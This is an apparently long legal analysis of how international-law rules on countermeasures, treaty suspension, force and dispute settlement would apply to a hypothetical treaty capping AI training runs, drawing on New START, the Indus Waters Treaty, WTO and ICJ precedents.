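In 2023 the United States tried to satisfy all these conditions. That February, Russia had declared that it was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) gives the American position that the suspension had no legal effect, so Russia remained bound and was in breach.

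The United States responded in two steps. From 30 March it withheld the data on nuclear forces that the two countries were supposed to exchange twice a year. From 1 June it stopped sending notices of the location and status of missiles and launchers, cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors, and withheld telemetry, the flight data from missile tests. Russia had already stopped sending data and notices and had been refusing American inspections. The United States kept to the treaty's central limits on weapons and continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under two older agreements. It told Russia of the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied.

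This response is about as safe as one can be on proportionality, and the refusal to exceed the central limits matters most for A. Withholding telemetry was probably not a countermeasure, because the treaty required an exchange only after the two sides had agreed on the number of launches, and Russia would not meet to agree on it. The measures were less reversible than the Department claimed. Inspectors can get new visas, but a notice that a missile moved in June is of little use in December. The Commission gives a very similar example of something a State cannot undo.

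The measures' main weakness was that they put little pressure on Russia. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quotes a US official who said on 2 June that, in talks the week before, Moscow had "refused to change their current course on New START". Those talks took place before most of the measures had started, so the refusal is only slight evidence that the measures failed. But they seem unlikely to have succeeded, because Russia had not tried to send an inspection team since February 2020 and so lost little when American bases were closed to its inspectors. A State that stops performing usually does not value the performance it receives in return, or it would have hesitated longer. Matching responses are therefore often poor at inducing compliance, though they are easy to defend in law.

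### Four answers to B's secret run

Assume that A can prove the run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and that the run injures A in the legal sense because it changes every party's position. A's government is considering four responses.

| Response | Pressure on B | Who bears the harm | Can A undo it? | Commensurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chip sales (clause 7) | Strong, unless B can get chips elsewhere | Mainly B's companies and A's chip makers | Mostly | Probably, with exceptions for hospitals |
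| Train an equally large model (clause 1) | Uncertain | C, and everyone if A cannot control the model | Partly, and less the more A uses it | Arguable towards B, but A has no excuse towards C |
| Publish the weights of a top model (clause 5) | None | Anyone whom its users might attack | No | No |
| Drop safeguards (clause 4) | Very little | Anyone whom its users might attack | Only for the future | No |

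Stopping chip sales comes closest to fitting the rules. It is likely to put pressure on B, which needs chips both to train its next model and to run its present one for many users. A can resume sales on the day B complies, but it cannot give back the months B lost, and if B spends those months building its own chip industry, A will never recover the market. The Commission would probably regard such effects as unavoidable. A should still exempt equipment that hospitals need.

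A could start judging the size of an embargo by comparing the number of chips it would withhold with the number B used beyond the cap. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, B's run would have occupied about 145,000 chips for 100 days. A run at the cap would have needed about 29,000 over the same period, so B used about 116,000 too many. If A normally sells B 400,000 chips a year, a total embargo for one year withholds about three and a half times the excess.

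That ratio alone doesn't make the embargo disproportionate. A's injury is the loss of its security against B, which the number of chips measures poorly, and B made its violation more serious by hiding the run. The Danube judgment is not much of an obstacle either, because Hungary had a right to its share of the river under general international law, whereas B's claim to A's chips comes only from clause 7. Still, A would be prudent to begin with the chips that go into large training centres and widen the embargo if B does nothing, because if it starts with a full embargo, it will have to explain why a narrower one would not have worked.

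A matching training run would also violate C's rights, because A cannot exceed the cap with respect to B alone, and Article 49(2) does not excuse the breach towards C. C could consent, and might if it feared B more than it feared A's model. Otherwise, A would have to rely on suspension under Article 60(2)(c).

The run might not induce B to do anything, either. It would make cheating less attractive by taking away part of B's advantage, but it would also give B a reason to start an even larger run before A caught up. It would pressure B only if A offered to put its model out of use when B did the same, and B believed the offer.

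Publishing weights fails every test. B could download A's best model for free, so the measure would reward the State it was meant to pressure. A could not recall the copies once B complied, so it could not meaningfully resume performing clause 5 for that model. Publication would also endanger people in A and C as well as in B.

Dropping safeguards would be a poor way to induce compliance, and a poor deterrent, because A's own people would share the danger. The only difference from publishing the weights is that A could restore the safeguards for future users if it kept the model on its own servers.

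### How much of a trained model A could take back

If C consented to a matching run, A would still have to show that it could reverse the run as far as possible. A could argue that stopping is enough, because Clause 1 forbids training runs above the cap and Article 49(3) mentions only the resumption of performance. But the Commission's commentary describes the purpose of countermeasures as restoring legality between the two States, rather than creating situations that nobody can rectify. If A returned to the cap but kept a model five times larger than the cap allows, it would keep the main thing that the cap was meant to prevent.

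A could delete the weights while inspectors watched, but the inspectors could only confirm that it had erased the copies they knew about, not that there were no others. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Locking the weights may be better than deleting them. A could encrypt them and split the key with C, so that nobody could use the model unless both agreed. If B later breached again, A and C could decrypt the model instead of repeating the training run. A would be more willing to lock its model than to destroy it, which would make its offer to B more believable. But locking would not affect copies A had already made, so C's inspectors would have to be present from the start of training.

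Neither method undoes what A has already gained from the model. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers with much less computation, and the small model might stay below 10^26 operations. The large model may also have found security flaws in B's software or improved the design of A's next chips, and A's engineers will remember which methods worked at that scale. These gains grow with use, so A can reverse most of the effects if it locks the model within a week of training it, but very few after using it in its laboratories for a year.

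So for a matching run to be reversible, A would have to carry it out under C's inspection and lock the model at once, leaving it unused while B decided whether to comply. A defence ministry would probably object that a locked model does not protect anyone. It would let A catch up quickly, which is useful, but much less useful than having caught up. And if A turned out to be unable to control the model, even training and testing it might be dangerous, and locking the files might come too late.

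### If B already has its lead

The most serious objection to countermeasures is that they may come after the damage. B's run is over, so B has nothing to stop. It has the model, has used it, and may have a lead that A will never close. A may use countermeasures only to induce compliance, and on this view it is too late for them to do that.

The law partly answers this, because the responsible State owes reparation as well as an end to the violation, and the Commission allowed countermeasures to enforce both. Otherwise a State that finished its violation quickly would be immune from countermeasures, however serious the violation. Reparation begins with restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation unless that is impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. For B, restitution would mean deleting or locking its model and the smaller models derived from it.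 A could keep its embargo until B did so.

But this runs into the same difficulty as A's own promise to undo a matching run, because B can lock its weights and still keep what it learned from them. For damage that restitution cannot repair, the law provides compensation, but only for losses that can be priced, and it is very hard to put a price on a military or scientific lead. A may most need a guarantee that B will not do it again, such as permanent monitoring of B's data centres. The Commission doubted that a State which had stopped its breach and paid compensation could properly face countermeasures merely because it had not given satisfaction, such as an apology, and it thought similar considerations applied to guarantees of non-repetition. A has a good but uncertain argument for an exception, because a guarantee would be worth more than an apology here.

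A proportionate countermeasure may also be too weak to make B give way. Article 51 requires it to be commensurate with the injury to A, not with the pressure needed to change B's conduct. Suppose that, in some common unit, the model is worth 100 a year to B and causes A a loss of 60. A countermeasure that caused B a loss of about 60 would be commensurate, but B would rather bear it than give up the model. Raising B's loss to 110 might work, but the measure would be harder to defend as proportionate.

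The gap is small if the two States are military rivals, because B's gain is then roughly A's loss and a commensurate measure already comes close to cancelling it. If the main danger is loss of control, the injury to A may be far greater than B's gain, which would allow A to take measures that outweigh the gain. The gap is widest when B profits mostly from selling useful services, which may not hurt A very much. C is also injured, and if it too loses 60 and takes its own measures, A and C can together impose 120 on B. That would outweigh B's gain, although a tribunal might ask whether the total was excessive.

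B's lead may also be less lasting than it looks. B needs chips to keep using a large model and to train the next one, while A and C get more out of the same computation every year as methods improve. An embargo therefore slows B while the others advance. A may welcome this effect but must not make it the embargo's purpose, and it would have to resume sales once B complied, even if B was still ahead.

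If B's lead is both permanent and decisive, countermeasures will not restore the balance. A State that wants to catch up needs to suspend the cap under Article 60(2)(c), which is dangerous when the parties fear both one another and losing control of AI. Countermeasures can still impose losses on B for as long as it refuses to repair the violation. B can foresee those losses before it starts the run, so an embargo that the other parties would reliably impose may be more useful as a deterrent than as a remedy.

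## Force, inspections, hotlines and tribunals

If a chip embargo does not make B give up its model, officials in A's government may propose destroying the data centre that holds it, sending B's inspectors home, cutting the hotline or boycotting the arbitration that clause 6 requires. Article 50 of the 2001 Articles rules out the attack and the boycott as countermeasures, but it does not mention inspections or hotlines.

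### No countermeasure by force

Under Article 50(1)(a), countermeasures may not affect a State's duty under the UN Charter to refrain from "the threat or use of force". Older law was more permissive, and the arbitrators who in 1928 condemned Germany's raids in Angola did not object to force as such. The Charter banned force between States in 1945, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that States must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force", a passage that *Countermeasures* quotes in support of the rule.

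Threats fall under the same ban. In June 2000 Surinamese patrol boats ordered a drilling rig out of disputed waters, where Guyana had licensed a Canadian company to look for oil. Suriname later argued that Guyana had acted unlawfully and that its own response was a justified countermeasure. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that the order was a threat of force, although no shots had been fired, and held that it is "a well established principle" that countermeasures may not involve force. Likewise, A could not justify as a countermeasure a threat to destroy the data centre unless B shut it down within a week, even if A never launched a missile.

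Article 50(1)(d) also bars countermeasures that affect "other obligations under peremptory norms". Two States cannot set such a norm aside by treaty, so one cannot do so alone. The bans on genocide and slavery are standard examples, and A is not considering anything similar. But the Commission allowed for norms that States recognise later. One could be a rule that nobody may ever build an AI its developers cannot control, though no consensus on this exists today. If the international community accepted it as a peremptory norm, A could not break it in response to B's breach, even if A ended the treaty.

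### Duties that keep the two sides talking

Under Article 50(2), a State taking countermeasures must still follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and the responsible State. It must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and consuls, and of their premises, archives and documents. According to *Countermeasures*, the Commission protected these duties mainly because they help resolve the dispute. Going to arbitration is not a moral duty like sparing prisoners, but if a State could suspend it, that State would disable the body that could decide whether it had the right to suspend anything.

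The International Court of Justice faced this problem in 1972. Hijackers had taken an Indian airliner to Lahore the year before and burned it, and India had closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. When Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, India argued that the Council had no jurisdiction because Pakistan's conduct over the hijacking was a material breach, so the aviation treaties no longer operated between them. The Court answered that if a mere allegation could disable a treaty's jurisdictional clauses, "means of defeating jurisdictional clauses would never be wanting". The ruling dealt with a claim of material breach, so A could not escape clause 6 by calling its response a suspension under Article 60 instead of a countermeasure.

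The Court applied similar reasoning to the hostage crisis in Tehran. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy and held its staff, with the Iranian government's approval. Iran did not appear before the Court, but complained in letters of a quarter of a century of American interference. The Court held in 1980 that even a justified complaint would not have excused the seizure, because diplomatic law already supplies the remedies: a government can expel a diplomat whom it suspects of spying, or break off relations. Although the United States had frozen Iranian assets and restricted trade, the Court let it rely on the dispute clause in a 1955 treaty between the two countries. It said that an alleged violation by either side could not stop the other from invoking that clause. So if B cheats on an AI treaty and A responds by embargoing B's chips, either can still take the other to arbitration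 under the treaty's arbitration clause.

The protection for diplomats still lets A recall its ambassador or expel B's, which are acts of retorsion, and suspend some diplomatic privileges as a countermeasure. But A may not search B's embassy for plans of the secret run or detain the science attaché who probably knows about it. Otherwise, as *Countermeasures* puts it, diplomats would be "resident hostages" for their government's conduct.

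### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

India made a similar argument in 2025. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan three western ones, on which India may build hydroelectric plants within certain limits. On 22 April 2025, armed men killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced it was putting the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan convincingly and permanently ended its alleged support for cross-border terrorism.

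India's decision to hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance looks like a countermeasure, since it answered an alleged wrong and would end when Pakistan changed its conduct. But according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025), India did not invoke the rules on countermeasures or on suspending treaties in its statements. In its letter to Pakistan, India cited population changes, the need for clean energy, terrorism, and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. India would have had difficulty pleading material breach, because it would have had to show that Pakistan had violated an essential provision of a treaty about rivers. A countermeasure would have suited India better because it does not require a breach of the same treaty, though India would still have had to prove that Pakistan was responsible for the attack that prompted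 the decision and that its own response was proportionate.

Pakistan had started a case about two Indian plants in 2016 before a Court of Arbitration formed under the treaty, with the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague as its secretariat. The arbitrators asked both governments whether India's announcement affected their power to continue the case, and only Pakistan replied. In June 2025 they ruled that the announcement did not affect it, because the treaty remains in force until both governments ratify another treaty ending it, and because a court's jurisdiction depends on the facts on the day the case begins. They therefore did not have to decide what "abeyance" meant, or whether a breach by Pakistan could have justified it.

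On 31 August 2026 the same court went further and ruled unanimously that the treaty was fully in force. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* reports that India had publicly cited an alleged material breach, terrorism, armed conflict and demographic change, among other grounds, and that the court found none of these justified suspension or termination. The court also barred India from building parts of the Ratle dam above certain levels until 90 days after a neutral expert decides on the design, a decision it expected in July 2027, according to Latif's *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (2026).

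India replied that the court had no jurisdiction and that India's own decision would stand. It had already begun enlarging the reservoirs of two plants in 2025, which Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) describes as its first apparent step outside the treaty. Bhutta (2026), in *Hague court upends India's IWT move*, reported from Islamabad that India was not sharing the river data that the treaty requires. The arbitration clause survived in law but did not bring India back to the treaty. The award may still help Pakistan to justify a countermeasure, or to object if India seeks international loans for its dams, but a former Pakistani water commissioner admitted to Bhutta that India was paying for them itself.

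### Which clauses of the example treaty should survive

Article 50(2)(a) directly covers clause 6. The Commission treats the original violation and the response to it as one dispute, so A must arbitrate about its embargo as well as about B's run. The protection would not cover an unrelated dispute over fishing rights.

The duty may have little effect in practice, however, because clause 6 sends disputes to "a panel that they appoint", and a party could prevent the panel from ever meeting by refusing to appoint anyone. The Indus treaty calls for seven arbitrators, two chosen by each government, but when India chose none, the court sat with the other five. Clause 6 needs a similar safeguard, such as letting an outside official fill the empty seats.

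Inspections are harder to classify. The case for protecting them is that a tribunal needs evidence to settle the facts about B's run, and A needs inspectors to know when B has complied and the embargo must end. The Indus treaty sends certain technical disputes to an engineer instead of to lawyers, so fact-finding can be part of dispute settlement. An inspection that A requests after accusing B is arguably part of dispute settlement too, but a routine annual visit is not.

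However, Article 50(2) lists only two duties that a State must still perform while taking countermeasures, and it could easily have listed more. The Commission's example of an irreversible countermeasure is withholding notice of an activity until after it has happened. This assumes that a State may sometimes withhold notice as a countermeasure. The United States took the same view in 2023, when it withheld data and notices from Russia under New START. Under the current text, A could probably turn away B's inspectors if the measure was proportionate and A could not reasonably have chosen a more reversible one.

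Suspending inspections in response to a breach would often be unwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that B has started a second secret run. Satellites and intelligence reports raise an alarm 90 per cent of the time when there is such a run, and 20 per cent of the time when there is not. Only one alarm in three is then correct (0.09 divided by 0.27). If inspectors reduce the false alarm rate to 2 per cent, five in six are correct. B also needs inspections to judge whether A is complying. If A closes its data centres to B's inspectors, B may wrongly conclude that A has abandoned the cap, and start another run in response.

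A also has to choose its legal route carefully, because suspending clause 2 under Article 60 frees B from admitting A's inspectors just when A most needs them there. If A takes a countermeasure instead, clause 2 stays in force and B still has to comply with it.

Clause 3 contains two duties, to keep the hotline and to give notice of serious incidents. The reasoning behind Article 50(2)(b) seems to fit the hotline, which lets States communicate in an emergency as an embassy would, but that paragraph protects diplomats from harm and does not oblige anyone to talk to them. A State that may break off diplomatic relations could claim that it may also cut the hotline. The better argument for keeping the hotline is that cutting it is a poor countermeasure, because doing so puts almost no pressure on B and makes it harder for B to announce that it is ready to comply.

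The case for keeping the duty to report incidents after a breach is stronger, at least where silence would put lives at risk. If thieves copied the weights of one of A's dangerous models and A did not warn B, the thieves could attack B's hospitals before anyone there had prepared. This meets the test proposed earlier for duties that should outlast a breach, because people who took no part in B's breach would be in danger without any further decision by A. A late warning about a minor fault would not meet that test.

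The main objection to making these clauses unsuspendable is that information is a bargaining tool. B's inspectors may learn how A protects its weights, or how far behind A's next model is, and B could use that knowledge to extend its lead. A government might prefer not to sign a treaty that requires it to keep giving a rival such information. This objection has some force, but withholding information gives A little leverage if B has lost interest in the treaty, as Russia had in New START. If B still values inspections, it probably wants to know whether A is keeping the cap, and A benefits from B knowing that.

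As a compromise, A could turn away B's inspectors while C's continue to visit and tell all three parties whether A is within the cap. B would get this information without seeing inside the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version, called managed access, which lets an inspected State cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors would be better protected if they worked for an agency created by the treaty. A host State that retaliated against them would breach an obligation to the agency, and the law of countermeasures could not excuse that breach because the agency has done nothing wrong.

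Negotiators could therefore state that the hotline, warnings of dangerous incidents and inspections after a complaint continue "under any circumstances", while allowing parties to suspend routine data exchanges. Clause 6 should include the same words, even though Article 50 already protects it, because they would make it harder for a government outside the Vienna Convention to argue that the ordinary rules do not apply.

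### Proposals to stop an AI project by force

Some people who fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, doubt that embargoes and tribunals could work in time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the example treaty's cap. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up. The coalition would therefore press other States with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, it would disrupt their development of superintelligence, and an article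 on "Protective Actions" would allow it to use sabotage or attack.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would explicitly require each party to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent such development in States that have not joined. The draft is offered as an illustration by people who say they are not well versed in international law.

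In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from deterrence instead of a treaty. They argue that any State that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattacks on training and, if necessary, by strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat of sabotage will deter States from trying.

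A strike on a data centre cannot be a countermeasure, because Article 50(1)(a) of the Articles on State Responsibility excludes force, and the 2007 award in *Guyana v. Suriname* applied the same rule to threats. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be, so a strategy that depends on threatening strikes is lawful only if the strikes themselves would be. Striking a project in State D, which never signed the treaty, is even harder to justify, because D has normally committed no wrongful act that would permit a countermeasure.

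Sabotage that destroys nothing physical is a harder case. If A secretly corrupted the data for B's next run, it would at least interfere in B's affairs, but many lawyers would not call this force, so A might be able to justify it as a countermeasure against B's breach. A would have to aim at making B comply and keep the damage reversible as far as possible. Secrecy makes compliance harder to achieve, since B cannot respond to pressure that it mistakes for a software fault. An operation that burned out B's chips would look much more like force.

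A would need another legal basis for an attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a State's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a State may also act against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack. If A fears that B will use the model to coerce it, A would have to show that an armed attack by B is imminent, and coercion alone is not one. If A fears that B will lose control of the model, there is no planned attack, because B does not want the accident either.

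Supporters can reply that by the time a superintelligence posed an imminent danger, it would be too late to stop it. Israel made a comparable argument when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that it could not wait for Iraq to build a weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike, though States have not reacted so firmly to every later strike of the kind. If fear of a future model justified bombing, B could also bomb A's data centres first, because A's own large models may endanger B as much as B's endanger A.

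The other difficulty is that A could attack by mistake. The website's draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Parties can accept this presumption between themselves, but it does not bind D, and A would still have to find out whether the limits had been exceeded. In the example above, two alarms in three were false when A had no inspectors in place, so if A launched a missile after every alarm, most of its targets would belong to a State that was complying.

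Necessity seems to fit the fear of an accident better, since it can excuse a State that breaks an obligation as its only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. But under Article 26 of the 2001 Articles, it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and at least the ban on aggression is one.

The Security Council could authorise force if it decided that a project threatened international peace. This is the safest legal route, and it requires neither an armed attack nor the target's consent. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it, so it will not work against any of them or, usually, against their allies. That rules out force against the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI. Those two could still lead a coalition against a smaller State if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it and at least nine of the Council's fifteen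 members voted in favour.

Prior consent would suit a treaty better, since a State may invite foreign forces to act on its territory. A, B and C could agree in advance that the others may disable a data centre that exceeds the cap. A partial precedent is the 1960 treaty on Cyprus, which let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to restore the island's agreed constitution. When Turkey invaded in 1974 and cited that right, governments and lawyers disagreed about whether "action" included force, and whether the UN Charter allows a State to consent to force in advance. A government that had just cheated would also withdraw its consent before an attack, and A probably could not hold it to the earlier promise. Consent would not cover D, which has not signed the treaty. The coalition could not obtain D's signature by threatening an attack, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty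 procured by an unlawful threat of force.

Parties can more safely consent to measures short of force. Scher and colleagues want AI chips to carry tamper-resistant mechanisms that reveal whether their owner is training a model or only running one. The example treaty could go further and provide that chips sold under clause 7 stop working in large clusters unless the seller renews a licence every few months. If B then hid a training run, A could refuse the renewal. This would have much of the effect of a strike on the data centre, and A would not need an excuse, because B had agreed to it. B would probably accept only if A could not refuse renewal on a pretext, and the arrangement would be useless against chips B had made itself.

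## Who decides that a breach has happened, and who may respond

A decides for itself whether B has broken the treaty, and no court has to confirm this before A responds. If A is wrong, a tribunal may not say so until years later. To prevent mistakes, both the Vienna Convention and the 2001 Articles require A to warn B first, but the Convention makes A wait much longer before responding.

### Two ways of giving notice

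| | Suspending or ending a treaty (Articles 65 to 67 of the Convention) | Countermeasures (Article 52 of the 2001 Articles) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Written notice to all the other parties, with the proposed measure and the reasons | A demand that the responsible State stop and make reparation |
| Before acting | Wait at least three months | Give notice of the decision and offer to negotiate; no fixed wait |
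| In an emergency | A shorter wait | Urgent measures without notice first |
| If the accused State objects | The parties must seek a peaceful settlement | The injured State may go ahead |
| Once a tribunal has the case | Its procedure applies | The injured State must suspend its measures if the violation has ceased |
| Last step | A formal document sent to the other parties | None |

Article 65 of the Convention (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition) lets A carry out its proposal only if no party objects during the notice period, so, at least on paper, B can stop A by objecting. "Special urgency" shortens that period but doesn't remove the right to object. If the parties don't settle the matter within twelve months of the objection, Article 66 lets any of them send it to a commission of conciliators, whose report is not binding. China excluded Article 66 when it joined the Convention,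 and the United States never joined. A dispute between those two could therefore go on indefinitely unless their treaty provided for arbitration, as clause 6 does.

A State outside the Convention may not have to wait three months. In the Danube case, Hungary and Slovakia agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflected customary law. But in 1998, in a case about the European Community's sudden suspension of an agreement with Yugoslavia, the European Court of Justice held that the specific requirements of Article 65 did not reflect customary law. The United States gave Russia only 60 days before it suspended the INF Treaty. A State outside the Convention should still give notice, reasons and time to reply, but it is unclear exactly how much time.

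Article 52 of the 2001 Articles sets no minimum waiting period before countermeasures. A must demand that B comply, tell B that it has decided on countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but it can do all this in one letter. It may act before giving notice if delay would defeat the measure. *Countermeasures* gives the example of a State that withdraws its assets from the injured State's banks to escape a freeze. Similarly, if A announced a chip embargo a month ahead, B could ask for early delivery of everything it had ordered, so A could reasonably hold back the shipments first and explain afterwards.

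A must suspend its countermeasures once B's violation has ceased and a tribunal that can bind both sides has the case. The International Law Commission reasoned that A could ask the tribunal for a temporary order instead. Clause 1 forbids the secret training run but not keeping the model, so B's violation arguably ceases on the day the training ends. If so, A would have to resume chip sales as soon as the arbitrators were in place, even though B still had the model.

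A would then depend on the panel's power to order B to lock the model away. Tribunals normally have this power, but clause 6 doesn't mention it. If B ignored the order or obstructed the panel, A could resume the embargo. The rule at least gives B a reason to appoint its arbitrators quickly, because A may continue the embargo until the panel is ready to act.

Negotiators could also copy the law of the sea, which has a standing tribunal that can issue temporary orders while the parties are still choosing arbitrators. In 2013 the tribunal took about a month to order Russia to release a Greenpeace ship and its crew, although Russia took no part in the case.

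### Why honest suspicion is no defence

Suppose A sees a data centre in B drawing enormous amounts of power, concludes that B is training a model above the cap, and cuts off chip sales. If B was only running its existing models for more customers, A has broken clause 7 and owes B compensation, even if its belief was sincere. The Commission calls this an "objective standard" in *Countermeasures*.

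The arbitrators in the 1978 dispute over flights to Paris seemed to suggest a more lenient rule, writing that a State may take countermeasures if, in its own view, another State has violated an obligation. But they found that France had broken the agreement, so they did not have to decide whether a mistaken belief would have justified countermeasures.

I think the strict rule is right whether or not A acted honestly, because someone has to bear the consequences of A's mistake, and B did nothing wrong.

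If honest belief were enough, two governments could also wrongly suspect each other, both stop performing, and destroy the treaty without either having broken it. The rule matters even more when A responds by exceeding the cap. If B turns out to have complied, A's run is the first material breach, and it entitles B and C to respond.

This rule favours a State that hides its violations well. A may be right about B and still be unable to prove it, because the evidence is inside B's data centres. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Britain could not show directly that Albania had known about the mines. The Court held that when one State has exclusive control of the territory, the other may rely more freely on inferences from the facts, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt. That would help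 A if it had, for example, shipping records, power readings and the testimony of an engineer who had left B, but not if it had only a single satellite image.

Governments can also feel certain about intelligence that is wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it still had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors, who had been back in the country for less than four months, had found no stockpiles, and none turned up after the invasion.

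A government that only suspects B can still use retorsion, such as ending voluntary research exchanges.

### States that are not injured

Only an injured State has a clear right to take countermeasures. B's secret run injures both A and C if the cap is interdependent, but a breach of clause 4 probably injures neither at first. Releasing a model without safeguards does not radically change the other parties' position on keeping their own safeguards, and A is no more affected than C until someone uses the model against A.

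A is then in the weaker position that Article 48 of the 2001 Articles describes. That article covers duties that protect the collective interest of a group of States, and duties owed to the international community as a whole. Any member of the group, or any State at all in the second case, may demand that the violation stop and that the responsible State make reparation to the victims. It is uncertain whether A may also withhold chips it has promised to supply, so an embargo in response to missing safeguards is harder to defend than one in response to the secret run.

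In 2000 the Commission provisionally adopted a rule that would have let other States take countermeasures at an injured State's request, and on their own initiative after serious breaches of duties owed to everyone. Several governments objected, and the final Article 54 only preserves whatever right these States have to take "lawful measures". The Commission avoided the word "countermeasures" to leave open whether these States may take them.

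The International Law Commission found some practice supporting a right of States to take countermeasures when they are not themselves injured by a breach. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western governments suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines without following the procedures in the aviation treaties. In 1998 Britain intended to give Yugoslavia the twelve months' notice that their aviation agreement required before a flight ban, but then banned Yugoslav flights at once, saying that President Milošević's record on human rights had "forfeited the right of his Government" to the notice. But when the Netherlands suspended treaty aid to Suriname in 1982, it relied on a change of circumstances rather than a right to take countermeasures. The Commission concluded that the practice was sparse, involved few States and did not show a clearly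 recognised right.

The largest example since then began in February 2022, when the European Union, the United States and others froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. EU leaders have said the assets should stay frozen until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine, which closely matches the conditions for a countermeasure. Yet the governments involved have seldom called the freeze a countermeasure, and some lawyers argue that it breaks no obligation, because a central bank's immunity protects it only from courts.

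Governments have spoken more directly about cyberattacks. In 2019 Estonia said that other States could take countermeasures to help a victim, while France said that they could not. Canada said in 2022 that it had not seen enough State practice to accept such a right. Ireland and Costa Rica supported it in some form in 2023. The case for collective countermeasures is stronger than it was in 2001, but a government that relied on it would still be taking a legal risk.

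Whether other States may also respond to a breach of an AI agreement matters most to small States. If B's model helped someone attack a country that sells B nothing important, that country could put little pressure on B without help from A and C. But if twenty States embargoed B because they all relied on the same faulty intelligence report, they would do far more damage than if A had made that mistake alone.

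### Whether a runaway AI project injures every State

If a project in State D, which never signed the treaty, produced an AI that its developers could no longer control, the whole world might be in danger. Even so, it is not clear that every State would count as injured under the rules.

D must first have violated an obligation. It has no duties under the AI treaty, but customary law requires every State to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to others. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice applied this duty to greenhouse gas emissions and said that States owe their obligations to protect the climate system to all other States. No court has applied the duty to AI. Doing so would be reasonable, since the duty covers risks as well as harm that has already happened, but D could reply that experts disagree about how likely a loss of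 control is.

Suppose a court accepted the duty and D had violated it. If the AI then shut down hospitals in C, C would be specially affected and therefore injured. Before such harm, though, every State might face the same danger, so none would be *specially* affected. States would also be injured if the breach radically changed every State's position on performing its own duty, but D's carelessness does not make it less important for A to control its own AI. So there could be no injured State in the legal sense, even though every State was in danger. Countermeasures would then depend on whether States that are not injured may take them, which the Commission left open.

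A could argue instead that D owes the duty of care separately to each State that it endangers, so that each is injured in its own right. A court would have good reason to accept this, because it might be too late to respond if States had to wait until the AI had hurt one of them. Among themselves, A, B and C could avoid the difficulty by stating in the treaty that any breach of clause 1 injures every party. They could also give non-party States a right to complain, since Article 36 of the Convention allows a treaty to create rights for such States if they assent.

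### Prior authorisation in world trade

The Convention (Article 60(4)) and the 2001 Articles (Article 55) both give way to special rules, so negotiators can also decide in advance who judges a breach. The World Trade Organization, for example, forbids its members to retaliate until it has authorised them to. In March 1999, after the organisation had ruled against Europe's restrictions on bananas, the United States began demanding extra guarantees from importers of certain European goods. Authorisation came almost seven weeks later. In 2000 a panel found that the United States had broken the rules by acting before it was authorised, even though its complaint about the banana restrictions was justified.

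Authorisation is very hard to block, because the organisation grants it unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to refuse it. But it can be slow. Brazil complained about American cotton subsidies in 2002, and the arbitrators only decided in 2009 how much it could retaliate. Retaliation is also meant only to end a continuing violation, so a member can break the rules for a while and stop before it suffers any penalty. The United States did this with its steel tariffs of 2002 and 2003. A developer could finish many training runs in that period.

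Authorisation also depends on having enough judges to hear appeals. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked appointments. A government that lost before a panel could then prevent authorisation by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate without authorisation in that situation. An AI treaty that required authorisation would need a similar exception, or a party accused of breach could protect itself by stopping the authorising body from working.

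### What AI treaty proposals provide

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects another of a breach notifies that party, the agreement's technical director and its Executive Council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The draft's commentary suggests that even five days may be too many. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can order an inspection, and the accused State must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

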